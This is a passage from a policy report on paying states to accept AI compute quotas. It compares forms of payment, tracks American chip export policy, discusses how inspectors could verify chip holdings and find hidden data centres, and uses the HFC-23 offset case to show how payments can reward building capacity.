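| Poorer states, in the MIRI plan | Supervised compute, technical help, a share of monitoring costs | Joining the coalition and its limits |
| States with many chips, in the MIRI plan | Trade benefits and access to AI technology | Moving their chips into monitored clusters |
| AI researchers, in the MIRI plan | Funded jobs in safer research | Giving up dangerous work |
| China, in Goldstein and Salib's proposal | Relief from throttling, and American restraint | Slowing its own development |

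None of these is quite the same as the 1994 bargain. The MIRI plan would pay states to join a system of rules, and it leaves the terms open: "We don't know all the specific methods and incentives that will ultimately be applied". It would also let a technical body change the training limits immediately when delay posed a security risk, though the members' council could object. There may be good reasons to lower a limit as better algorithms get more out of the same chips, but a state that had agreed on a price for one quota could then have to give up more for the same payment.

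### How much relief from throttling is worth

The most obvious way for the United States to hold China back is to restrict its access to chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the effect by comparing two policies. Under the first, Washington makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the second, it enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may now buy. The middle columns show the ratio of the compute the United States would have in 2030 to the compute Chinese firms could use. The last column is calculated from those ratios, assuming the same American total under both policies.

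| China's own chip production | American lead if Washington makes deals | American lead under strict controls | Chinese compute lost to strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | About 70% |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | About 40% |

Throttling would therefore hurt China a good deal in either case, but much less if Chinese factories do well, which China is trying hard to ensure. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. Opponents of tighter controls argue that the controls speed up this effort, and if so, each use of the threat makes the next one weaker.

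The threat of chip controls must also come with a credible promise to spare China if it slows down, which matters as much here as in Volpe's account of nuclear bargaining. Many American supporters of the controls want them whether or not China slows down, because they want the United States to win. China could reasonably suspect that it would face the controls even if it slowed its own development.

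Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, unlike the Korean bargain, both sides would limit the same thing, so American restraint would be part of China's payment. That restraint would need no money from Congress, and China could respond to an American breach by speeding up again. But this works only between rivals of roughly similar strength. A small country's promise to slow down would do little for the United States, and the small country would gain little from an American promise that still left it far behind.

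### Payments that add to AI capability

Heavy fuel oil was fairly safe to give North Korea, but it would be a poor payment for accepting a compute quota, because electricity is one of a data centre's main needs. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The oil promised to North Korea could have generated roughly 210 megawatts, enough to run 150,000 H100s.

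The next table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the draft treaty's training ceiling, at the speed assumed above. The 760 chips are roughly equivalent to a limit in an American export rule of November 2026, described below. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), the United Arab Emirates secured its 500,000 chips a year in a 2025 deal with Washington. The table treats these chips as H100s, although newer chips are faster.

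| Number of chips | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Cluster size at which the draft treaty requires supervision | 5 years |
| 760 | Size at which American rules restrict renting to Chinese firms | 38 days |
| 150,000 | Chips that North Korea's oil could have powered | 5 hours |
| 500,000 | One year's supply to the United Arab Emirates | 1.4 hours |

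Paying in chips is even more directly contradictory, since the payer would be supplying what it wants to limit. It could make sense as an exchange, in which a state traded unmonitored chips for fewer or better-supervised ones. Money is safer only if the quota covers everything the state might buy with it. A state whose quota covered only declared data centres could spend the money on an undeclared one.

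Supervised compute avoids some of this. The recipient could use chips to design medicines or run public services while someone else checked that it was not training a forbidden model. But rented capacity still has to count against the quota. In Rhodium's first scenario, Chinese firms gain on the United States partly by renting American machines.

Access to finished models looks safer still, because a country can use a model without having the chips to train one. But the difference between using models and developing them is shrinking as AI companies use their models to write code and improve the next generation. Rhodium thinks models that build their successors without human help may be close. A payer would therefore have to prevent the models it supplied from helping with AI research, while still giving the recipient enough to make the quota worthwhile. It could not enforce that restriction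 after handing over a copy of the model itself.

Of the payments listed, trade relief helps a country's AI programme least. Cheaper exports of farm goods or holiday decorations make the country richer, as every other payment would, but they do little for AI directly.

### Payments that are easy to stop

The payer wants to be able to stop quickly if the recipient cheats, but the recipient wants payments to be hard to stop because it fears that the payer will stop for some other reason. Under the 1994 agreement, this conflict was milder for the oil than for the reactors. KEDO could cancel the next tanker, and North Korea would still have the oil it had already received. A half-built reactor, however, was useless to North Korea.

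Supervised compute is the easiest form of payment to withdraw. The operator can cut off a customer within minutes and rent the same chips to someone else, so stopping costs it almost nothing. A country that had come to depend on the service for its hospitals and banks might suffer badly. This would give the country a strong reason to obey the quota, but the payer could also threaten to cut off the service to get other things, such as a vote at the United Nations or a military base.

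The chips' location matters, because a recipient that had them in its own territory could seize them in a dispute. The payer would then lose the hardware and its control over how the recipient used it. Under the MIRI plan, each member keeps its own chips in monitored clusters at home, which protects countries that already have many chips but not a poor country using another member's cluster.

Chips that a state owns outright are harder to take back. But they wear out and fall behind newer models, so the payment loses its value within a few years and the recipient needs new deliveries. This makes chips more like the fuel oil promised to North Korea than the reactors.

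Trade relief is the only common payment whose withdrawal usually hurts both sides. If Washington raised tariffs again, American importers would pay part of the cost, and the other government could retaliate. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to what it considered appropriate levels, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China has more reason to believe American trade promises because it can retaliate in this way, which few other countries could do.

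### American chip policy since April 2025

Most of the payments in these proposals would depend on American chips, and therefore on American export policy, which has changed direction repeatedly. The table draws mainly on Bauerle Danzman's account and on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest change.

| Date | Change | Access to American chips |
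|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, two days before companies had to comply | Looser for some, unclear for others |
| August 2025 | It lets Nvidia and AMD resume sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
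| December 2025 | It approves sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent | Looser |
| January 2026 | It replaces a presumption against exporting advanced chips to China with case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese firms abroad and adds licence requirements for five countries | Tighter |

The November rule shows how quickly a payment in compute could disappear. It requires a licence to supply chips for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule took effect as soon as it was published on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The public can comment on it until 19 January.

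Chinese firms had been renting this capacity through what the US government considered a loophole, so Washington broke no promise to them by closing it. The other changes didn't break an agreement with China to exchange chips for restraint either, because none existed. The record therefore shows how fast American policy can change, but not that the United States would violate a treaty. Morrison Foerster also sees a steady trend toward tighter controls since 2022, despite the interruptions.

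But a payment in chips or compute would go through the same government office and rest on much the same legal powers. Every change in the table came under one president, so a recipient that worried only about the next election would underestimate the risk.

Rivalries within the administration added to the unpredictability. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The rule came shortly after leaks about the Commerce Department's handling of a company suspected of supplying compute to Chinese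 customers. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between deals and strict controls is most likely, with no clear victory for either side.

Countries friendly to the United States have had similar trouble. Under the Diffusion Rule, South Korea would have had the best terms for buying chips. After Washington dropped the rule, Bauerle Danzman writes, American officials asked South Korea to invest in American data centres in return for access. The November rule then added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips would be diverted. A medium-sized country considering a paid quota would probably learn more from these cases than from China's, since it too would have little power to retaliate.

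### How the payments compare

The comparison below is this report's own reasoning from the Korean case and the recent record. Mutual restraint means the payer accepts a limit on its own AI development in return.

| Payment | Does it add to AI capability? | Cost to the payer of stopping | Cost to the recipient if it stops | How well it would survive a new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if the recipient can buy hidden capacity | None; it saves money | Loses future payments | Poorly, if it needs a yearly vote |
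| Fuel or electricity | Yes | Little | Shortages, after any stored fuel runs out | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Supervised compute | Somewhat | Very little | Immediate and possibly severe | Poorly; an official can cut it off |
| Chips | Yes, directly | Lost sales | Small at first, then growing as chips age | Well for chips delivered, poorly for the rest |
| Model access | Somewhat, and increasingly | Lost sales | Immediate | Poorly; an official can cut it off |
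| Trade relief | Very little | Higher prices and possible retaliation | Lost exports | Moderately, if businesses in both countries defend it |
| Mutual restraint | No | The other side speeds up too | It faces a faster rival | Uncertain; each new government may want to race |

Trade relief looks best on these criteria, and it has a modest precedent in North Korea's pause in long-range missile tests. But a president can often reverse it without Congress, and a country that trades little with the payer would gain little. For a poor country, supervised compute may be worth more, provided that the payer would lose something by withdrawing it.

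### Making the payer harder to stop

One remedy is to set money aside in advance. If a quota costs $2 billion a year, the payer could deposit $10 billion with an international bank, which would release $2 billion each year after inspectors confirmed that the recipient had stayed within its limit. The payer's legislature would vote once instead of five times, and a new government could not cancel the payments by leaving them out of its budget.

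A fund could also reduce the price. In the earlier model of secret cheating, with an even chance of detection, removing a 10 per cent yearly risk that the payer would abandon the deal cuts the necessary payment by more than a third. In practice a fund would remove only part of that risk, because it would eventually run out and refilling it would require another vote.

The difficult part is deciding whether the bank should keep paying when inspectors and the two governments disagree. If it does, a cheating state can profit by dragging the dispute out. Under this rule, oil would have kept flowing to North Korea in late 2002 while it bought centrifuge parts. If the bank withholds the money, a payer that wants to leave has a reason to invent an accusation. In 2002, withholding would have produced much the same result as the actual suspension. A compromise would be to release part of the money,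 say half, during the dispute and set a deadline for settling it.

A deposit works less well for other payments, because stored chips lose value and computing time can't be stored. The payer could instead put up a bond, a sum it would forfeit to the recipient if it cut off supervised compute without a finding that the recipient had cheated. The bond would make stopping expensive, which it otherwise is not. But it would be hard to persuade a legislature to risk money on behalf of a foreign government, and opponents would call the bond a ransom.

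Legislation is another remedy, and the Agreed Framework suffered from its absence. If a law authorised several years of payments, opponents would have to win a vote to stop the payments. A treaty would carry more weight, but it needs two-thirds of the US Senate. Either might take a long time to approve, and legislators would add conditions, each of which could later serve as a reason not to pay. The timing could also be awkward because Congress is about to change hands, as it did soon after the Framework. Democrats have won both houses for the session that begins in January 2027.

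A formal rule also doesn't guarantee that officials will act on it. The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months after the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. Bauerle Danzman also cites a rule against Chinese technology in cars that remains in force although the office responsible for it has lost much of its capacity. A law promising supervised compute would need staff to run the clusters and money to maintain them, and a hostile administration could fail to provide either without repealing the law.

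The third remedy is to divide the bargain into small, matched instalments. If a payer owes $12 billion a year and pays monthly after each inspection, neither side can lose more than about a month's performance when the other defaults. Compute is easy to divide this way, and operators can restart the chips quickly if a payment doesn't arrive. The US–China trade truce works a little like this. In September the two governments extended it by only two months, so each could soon reconsider if the other fell short.

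Short instalments also have drawbacks. Monthly payments create twelve occasions a year for a dispute, and a two-month truce gives little assurance to a company deciding whether to build a factory. Some concessions also cannot be made in instalments. A country that gives up a planned chip plant may need years to revive it after noticing a missed payment.

Under the MIRI plan, a state that wanted to leave the coalition would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and other assets that could support superintelligence. This rule is meant to stop a member from leaving with enough compute to race ahead. But it also means that an unpaid state could not respond by taking its chips back, which is the protection that instalments are supposed to give. The plan has no matching obligation for a member that stops delivering benefits. An agreement could require the payer to give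 the same 12 months' notice, keep paying until the clusters were gone, and deposit a full year's payment before the recipient moved its first chips.

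## Whether paying for a compute quota would lead states to hide compute

A compute quota gives a state a reason to hide chips even without payment, because hidden chips let it use more compute than the quota allows. Payment can strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on how the payer calculates the amount and how likely inspectors are to find undeclared chips.

### The ceiling and the payment

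A limit can lead a state to hide things even when no payment is attached. North Korea understated its plutonium in May 1992, more than two years before the Agreed Framework promised it fuel oil. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which offered no payment, and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history, as R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recounts. Ending a payment doesn't reliably stop the hiding, since North Korea went on building centrifuges for years after the oil stopped.

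Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have written mostly about detection, so the effect of payment has to be inferred from the Korean case and some simple arithmetic. One danger is that payment could free money for hidden chips, even if it comes as fuel or food, because the state no longer has to buy those things. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so 10,000 of them would cost $400 million before buildings and electricity. A poor state might need the payment to afford that, while a rich one would hardly notice the cost. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that year at $650 billion, or about $400 million every five and a half hours.

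A badly designed payment can also reward the false declaration itself. Suppose a state holds 60,000 chips, and the payer gives it $5,000 a year for each chip by which its declared stock falls short of 100,000. The state earns $200 million a year if it declares honestly. If it leaves out 10,000 chips, it earns $250 million, even if it never uses the hidden chips. A flat $200 million a year for holding no more than 60,000 chips would remove that reward, although the state would still benefit from using any chips it hid.

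Paying a state to keep to a compute quota discourages it from hiding compute if the payments stop when it is caught. But in the earlier model of secret cheating, extra money deters little when inspectors are unlikely to find what the state is hiding.

The payer must also be willing to stop paying. In 2002 the United States went straight from regular oil deliveries to none. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and investigate. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks at a particular place, then a temporary halt to some computing clusters, then a partial penalty. A payer could withhold a growing share of the money at each step, so the state would start losing money before the evidence was conclusive.

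Offering a state supervised compute instead of money would give it less reason to hide chips. A state that can run its hospitals and laboratories on lawful chips needs hidden ones mainly for work that the agreement forbids, so it would also have more trouble giving an innocent explanation if inspectors found them.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would probably begin with the companies that make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Under the plan in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), the leading producers would hand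 over detailed records of what they had made and sold. Inspectors would compare the total with what each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use as a precaution.

Someone still has to establish where the chips went. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

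The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its proposed Plan A would have two rival countries move their chips into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and by spotting the largest data centres, which are conspicuous. This is plausible, since governments could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see. But 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a much larger median estimate for a secret project, equal to 1.5 million H100s before allowing for the chance of detection. That estimate assumes the world deliberately keeps adding compute.

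A sales record may also be out of date, because buyers can move or resell chips. Epoch AI uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how much compute smugglers have brought into China. In one of those investigations, Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean cloud company seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. American officials have put location trackers in some suspect shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

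Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only need to search for hidden chips among those that existed when the agreement began. North Korea's undeclared plutonium was a similar problem in 1994. The negotiators postponed dealing with it, and some of the evidence decayed. Governments considering a quota could start collecting chip sales records now, before they agree on a ceiling or a price.

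Counting chips may work better than looking for data centres, even though data centres are much bigger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a data centre may be too small to stand out and still matter, because developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and newer chips do the same work with less power. Inspecting every large data centre would also take inspectors into many places that have no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres use goes to computing other than AI. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

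But Scher and Thiergart would also monitor buildings, because inspectors can find an uncounted chip only by finding where it runs.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is often the clearest sign of a data centre from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites of more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket.

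Electricity records can help too, since a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories. Epoch AI estimates a site's size from its cooling equipment, but says the true capacity may be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention, could add up to a lot of compute.

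Satellite images are still a useful check on what companies and officials report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies.

All these results come from open research on sites that nobody was trying hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a determined state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

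Inspectors need to visit suspicious sites because a picture of a building cannot show what the computers inside are doing. If a search wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 ordinary data centres, inspectors would have 50 of them to visit before they could be confident about the one hiding compute. If the agreement did not already give inspectors the right to visit, a state could demand payment each time, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri. A quota agreement should therefore include a fixed number of visits each year at no extra charge.

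People may reveal hidden compute that pictures don't show. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including construction workers or suppliers' staff. A secret project of that kind would have many potential informants, although a state could choose loyal people and frighten the rest. Data-centre suppliers could also report unusual orders. North Korea was one of the most closed countries in the world, yet a senior defector described its enrichment deal with Pakistan.

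Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and site visits only as supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and on security features inside chips or sensors attached to them. The chip features and sensors need much more development before a government could rely on them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) also found no foolproof method and recommended combining several, so that one covers another's weaknesses. That advice still holds, since *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the options in late November and described mechanisms of varying maturity that needed more research and testing.

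### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose inspectors miss 10,000 chips, about one in every 2,000 in the world. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but does useful work only 40 per cent of the time because it often waits for data. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster would perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than eight times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the cluster would need about 14 megawatts, the power used by 13,000 American homes.

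The hidden cluster's power draw would be unremarkable for a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The largest American sites are approaching a gigawatt, about 70 times the hidden cluster's draw. A satellite search would have a fair chance of spotting the building, but someone would still have to work out that it was not an ordinary data centre.

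Whether the cluster could break the agreement depends on the ceiling the parties set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain size. The MIRI draft treaty has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and two separate plans, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti and colleagues, propose 10²⁷. The table uses the same assumptions about each chip's speed and power.

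| Limit on a training run | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI) | 3 days | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 29 days | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 8 years | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to police, because breaking it within 100 days would take a data centre so large that satellites could hardly miss it. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to police, because 290 chips could break it in the same time and would not stand out in satellite images. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Their plan therefore depends on an almost complete count of the chips.

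### Chips compared with centrifuges

The hidden cluster would give off about 14 megawatts of heat. The small reactor at Yongbyon produced 25 megawatts, while the 2,000 centrifuges that Hecker saw probably drew less than 0.2 megawatts. In heat output alone, the cluster would be much closer to North Korea's plutonium plants, which inspectors monitored successfully, than to its enrichment plant, which outsiders failed to notice, but other differences make chips harder to monitor.

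| | AI chips | Centrifuges | Which is easier to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | One company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced | States can build them from parts bought from many suppliers | Chips |
| Power | 14 megawatts for 10,000 | Under 0.2 megawatts for 2,000 | Chips |
| Ordinary uses | Millions in commercial use around the world | Few outside the nuclear fuel industry | Centrifuges |
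| Amount needed | Falls as algorithms improve | About 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a bomb | Centrifuges |
| Time needed | 100 days for the run above | About seven and a half months per bomb at the 2010 plant's full capacity | Centrifuges |
| Product | A file that people can copy and send | A material that inspectors can weigh and measure | Centrifuges |

Because chips have ordinary uses, finding them would not be enough to show a breach. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips would also have to show that the state had failed to declare them or had used them for something forbidden. The IAEA did not have this problem at Yongbyon, and a centrifuge hall found in North Korea in 2002 would itself have been evidence of a breach. A breach is easier to show under a quota on holdings than under a limit on use, because any undeclared cluster above the reporting size breaks the rules whatever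 it is used for.

### Capability that a chip count misses

The closest counterpart in AI to North Korea's enrichment programme is progress that needs no additional chips.

Better algorithms are the most important example. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If the rate continued for three years, the 100-day run in the example could achieve what now takes about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the highest proposed limit. Progress could be faster if AI systems did more of the research.

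A state can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that this can add real capabilities without a new training run. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, this use and continuing research account for a growing share of AI companies' computing. A limit on the size of training runs does not restrict the computing spent on answers, but a ceiling on the total number of chips does, since the same chips have to handle both training and answering.

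The chip count may also miss hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that consumer chips are poor substitutes, because slow connections and limited memory waste much of their power when people combine them. Scher and Thiergart agree that leading AI work mostly uses specialised chips but caution that this may change. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the usual measures give a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which becomes less informative as designers try new types of chip. Two states with equal quotas could therefore have quite different amounts of usable compute.

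Unlike North Korea's enrichment programme, which broke a promise, research into better algorithms may break no rule. In that case the payer would have no grounds to stop paying, so the threat of losing the money would not deter the research. The money might even help fund it, especially if the quota left the state's best engineers with fewer chips and more time to think about using them efficiently.

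The MIRI plan would restrict some research directly to close this gap. The AI Frontiers proposal would put inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and computing job records and limit the use of AI to design better AI. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold capabilities below a fixed level indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before other people can build such systems. On that view, a paid quota would delay new capabilities by a few years, and its price should reflect that.

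### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspecting companies and their research more closely would make cheating harder, but it would also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this tradeoff to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know whether the rival is cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war.

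Daley applies their argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might want to know how many chips a country had, how it had connected them and how busy they were. They could learn from the same information how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

Nuclear negotiators faced this conflict in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

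Better monitoring software may not solve the problem. Daley points out that software good enough to find a forbidden training run in a stream of data may also work out a company's research schedule from it. The inspected state worries about what future software could extract from the same records, so it provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand stronger proof, which requires more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

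AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are not very safe already. Staff move between companies, information circulates widely inside them, and foreign governments can bribe employees or break into computers. Inspectors would therefore give away little that a determined rival could not already obtain. This argument is reasonable for algorithms at leading American and Chinese companies, but less convincing for military uses of compute, which governments protect more carefully. Stealing a secret is also slower and riskier than reading it with permission.

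The argument also assumes that the inspections go both ways. In a paid quota with a smaller country, the payer might inspect the recipient without opening its own data centres to inspectors. Money could compensate for lost trade secrets, but hardly for information that would help an enemy choose targets. North Korea cited military secrecy when it closed two suspected waste sites to inspectors in 1993. A recipient might also hide its weaknesses, because the payer would want to pay less if inspectors discovered that the recipient could never have built as much compute as it said.

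Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a state is complying without exposing related secrets, and that lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have demonstrated something like this for six narrow tasks, which is a long way from an agreement between hostile governments. Counting chips would be an easier start. Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of who owns which chips much less sensitive than one covering the models and code that run on them. A simple ceiling on chip holdings would therefore cause fewer disputes over secrecy, but it would leave much of what a state does with its chips unmonitored.

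### Whether limits bind only the honest side

R Street, a free-market American think tank, wants the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. It argues that a limit restrains the country that honours it and gives an advantage to the one that does not. McGuire is more specific in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, where he expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

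R Street draws its evidence from two treaties. Japan accepted limits on battleships in 1922, then withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other parties had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons convention but cheated in secret. R Street expects both problems with AI, since "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" and researchers who comply look the same as researchers who cheat.

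Inspectors can count chips, so chips provide something like naval tonnage, though the total will not show how capable a country's models are, just as tonnage did not show how well a navy could fight. The Soviet example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the biological weapons convention had no standing system of international inspection, and Daley notes that it still has none. The convention resembles North Korea's unmonitored promise about enrichment more than it does the plutonium freeze. That freeze held for as long as inspectors were at Yongbyon, so a limit can evidently bind a dishonest government where someone monitors compliance.

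A state could also withdraw openly, as Japan did. A payment would give it some reason to stay. If it left anyway, the other side could restart its own idle chips, but it could not quickly make up for factories it had never built.

Secret cheating would hurt the honest side more under a stricter limit. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. Ten thousand hidden chips would be a tiny fraction of either total, but CSIS considers a country's total less important than how much compute it can concentrate in one laboratory, which a strict agreement would limit. If everyone else kept to 10²⁴ operations per run, the hidden cluster could carry out a run 35 times as large as any lawful one. If the limit were 10²⁷, its run would be only 3.5 per cent of the largest lawful one.

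R Street's objection is therefore strongest against strict limits like MIRI's, under which even a few hundred hidden chips would be worth having. Paying states to accept such a limit would do little to deter cheating unless inspectors could find clusters that small.

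## Whether paying for a compute quota would reward building capacity to be bought off

The price of a compute quota depends on what the state would have built without the agreement, which nobody can observe. The state knows its own plans better than outsiders do, and it earns more if the payer overestimates them.

### Announced plans and finished chips

Suppose the quota is 100,000 chips and the payer offers $10,000 a year for each chip that a state forgoes:

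yearly payment = $10,000 × (baseline − 100,000)

A state that planned to own 150,000 chips would earn $0.5 billion a year. If it announced a plan for 300,000 and the payer believed it, it would earn $2 billion. The false announcement would bring in an extra $1.5 billion a year and cost little more than a press conference and some architects' drawings.

The payer could ignore plans and pay only for chips that a state already owns and agrees to switch off. The state then couldn't earn money by bluffing, but it could still earn money by building capacity. A $30,000 chip earns back its price in three years, ignoring power and depreciation, even if it never does any computing. If the state values each year's money at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the chip breaks even in the fourth year.

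A lower rate would help. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and would earn its owner $45,000. A state that never buys the chip loses only the $15,000 profit, or $3,000 a year. Buying a chip to leave it idle is profitable only if the rate is above $6,000 a year, because five payments must cover the price. Any rate between $3,000 and $6,000 would therefore compensate an honest state for chips it has not bought, without making idle chips profitable.

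Once the state has bought the chip, however, switching it off costs the full $45,000, or $9,000 a year. A payer that offers that much makes it worthwhile to build capacity just to collect the payment. Agreeing on a quota before states buy their chips is therefore much cheaper. But even a lower rate does not stop a state from inflating its plans. At $4,000 a chip, the false announcement still raises the yearly payment from $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion.

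### Factories that were paid to destroy their own waste

The closest measured case of this problem comes from climate policy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the Clean Development Mechanism, under which projects in developing countries earned a credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Polluters in rich countries bought the credits to meet their emissions limits.

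Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted one ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so a factory received 11,700 credits for each ton it burned. Installing the equipment cost about $13.6 million, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). The table shows what a factory making 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year could earn at $10 a credit.

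| HFC-23 as a share of refrigerant output | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Income a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 tons | 3.5 million | $35 million |
| 1.4%, long regarded as best practice | 140 tons | 1.6 million | $16 million |
| 1% | 100 tons | 1.2 million | $12 million |

A manager who improved the process from 3 per cent waste to 1.4 per cent would have lost about $19 million a year.

The regulators had foreseen this danger and set two limits for each factory. They capped the refrigerant production that could earn credits at the factory's highest yearly output in 2000–2004, and the waste rate at its lowest in those years or 3 per cent, whichever was less. These limits stopped factories from raising their waste indefinitely, but gave them no reason to reduce it.

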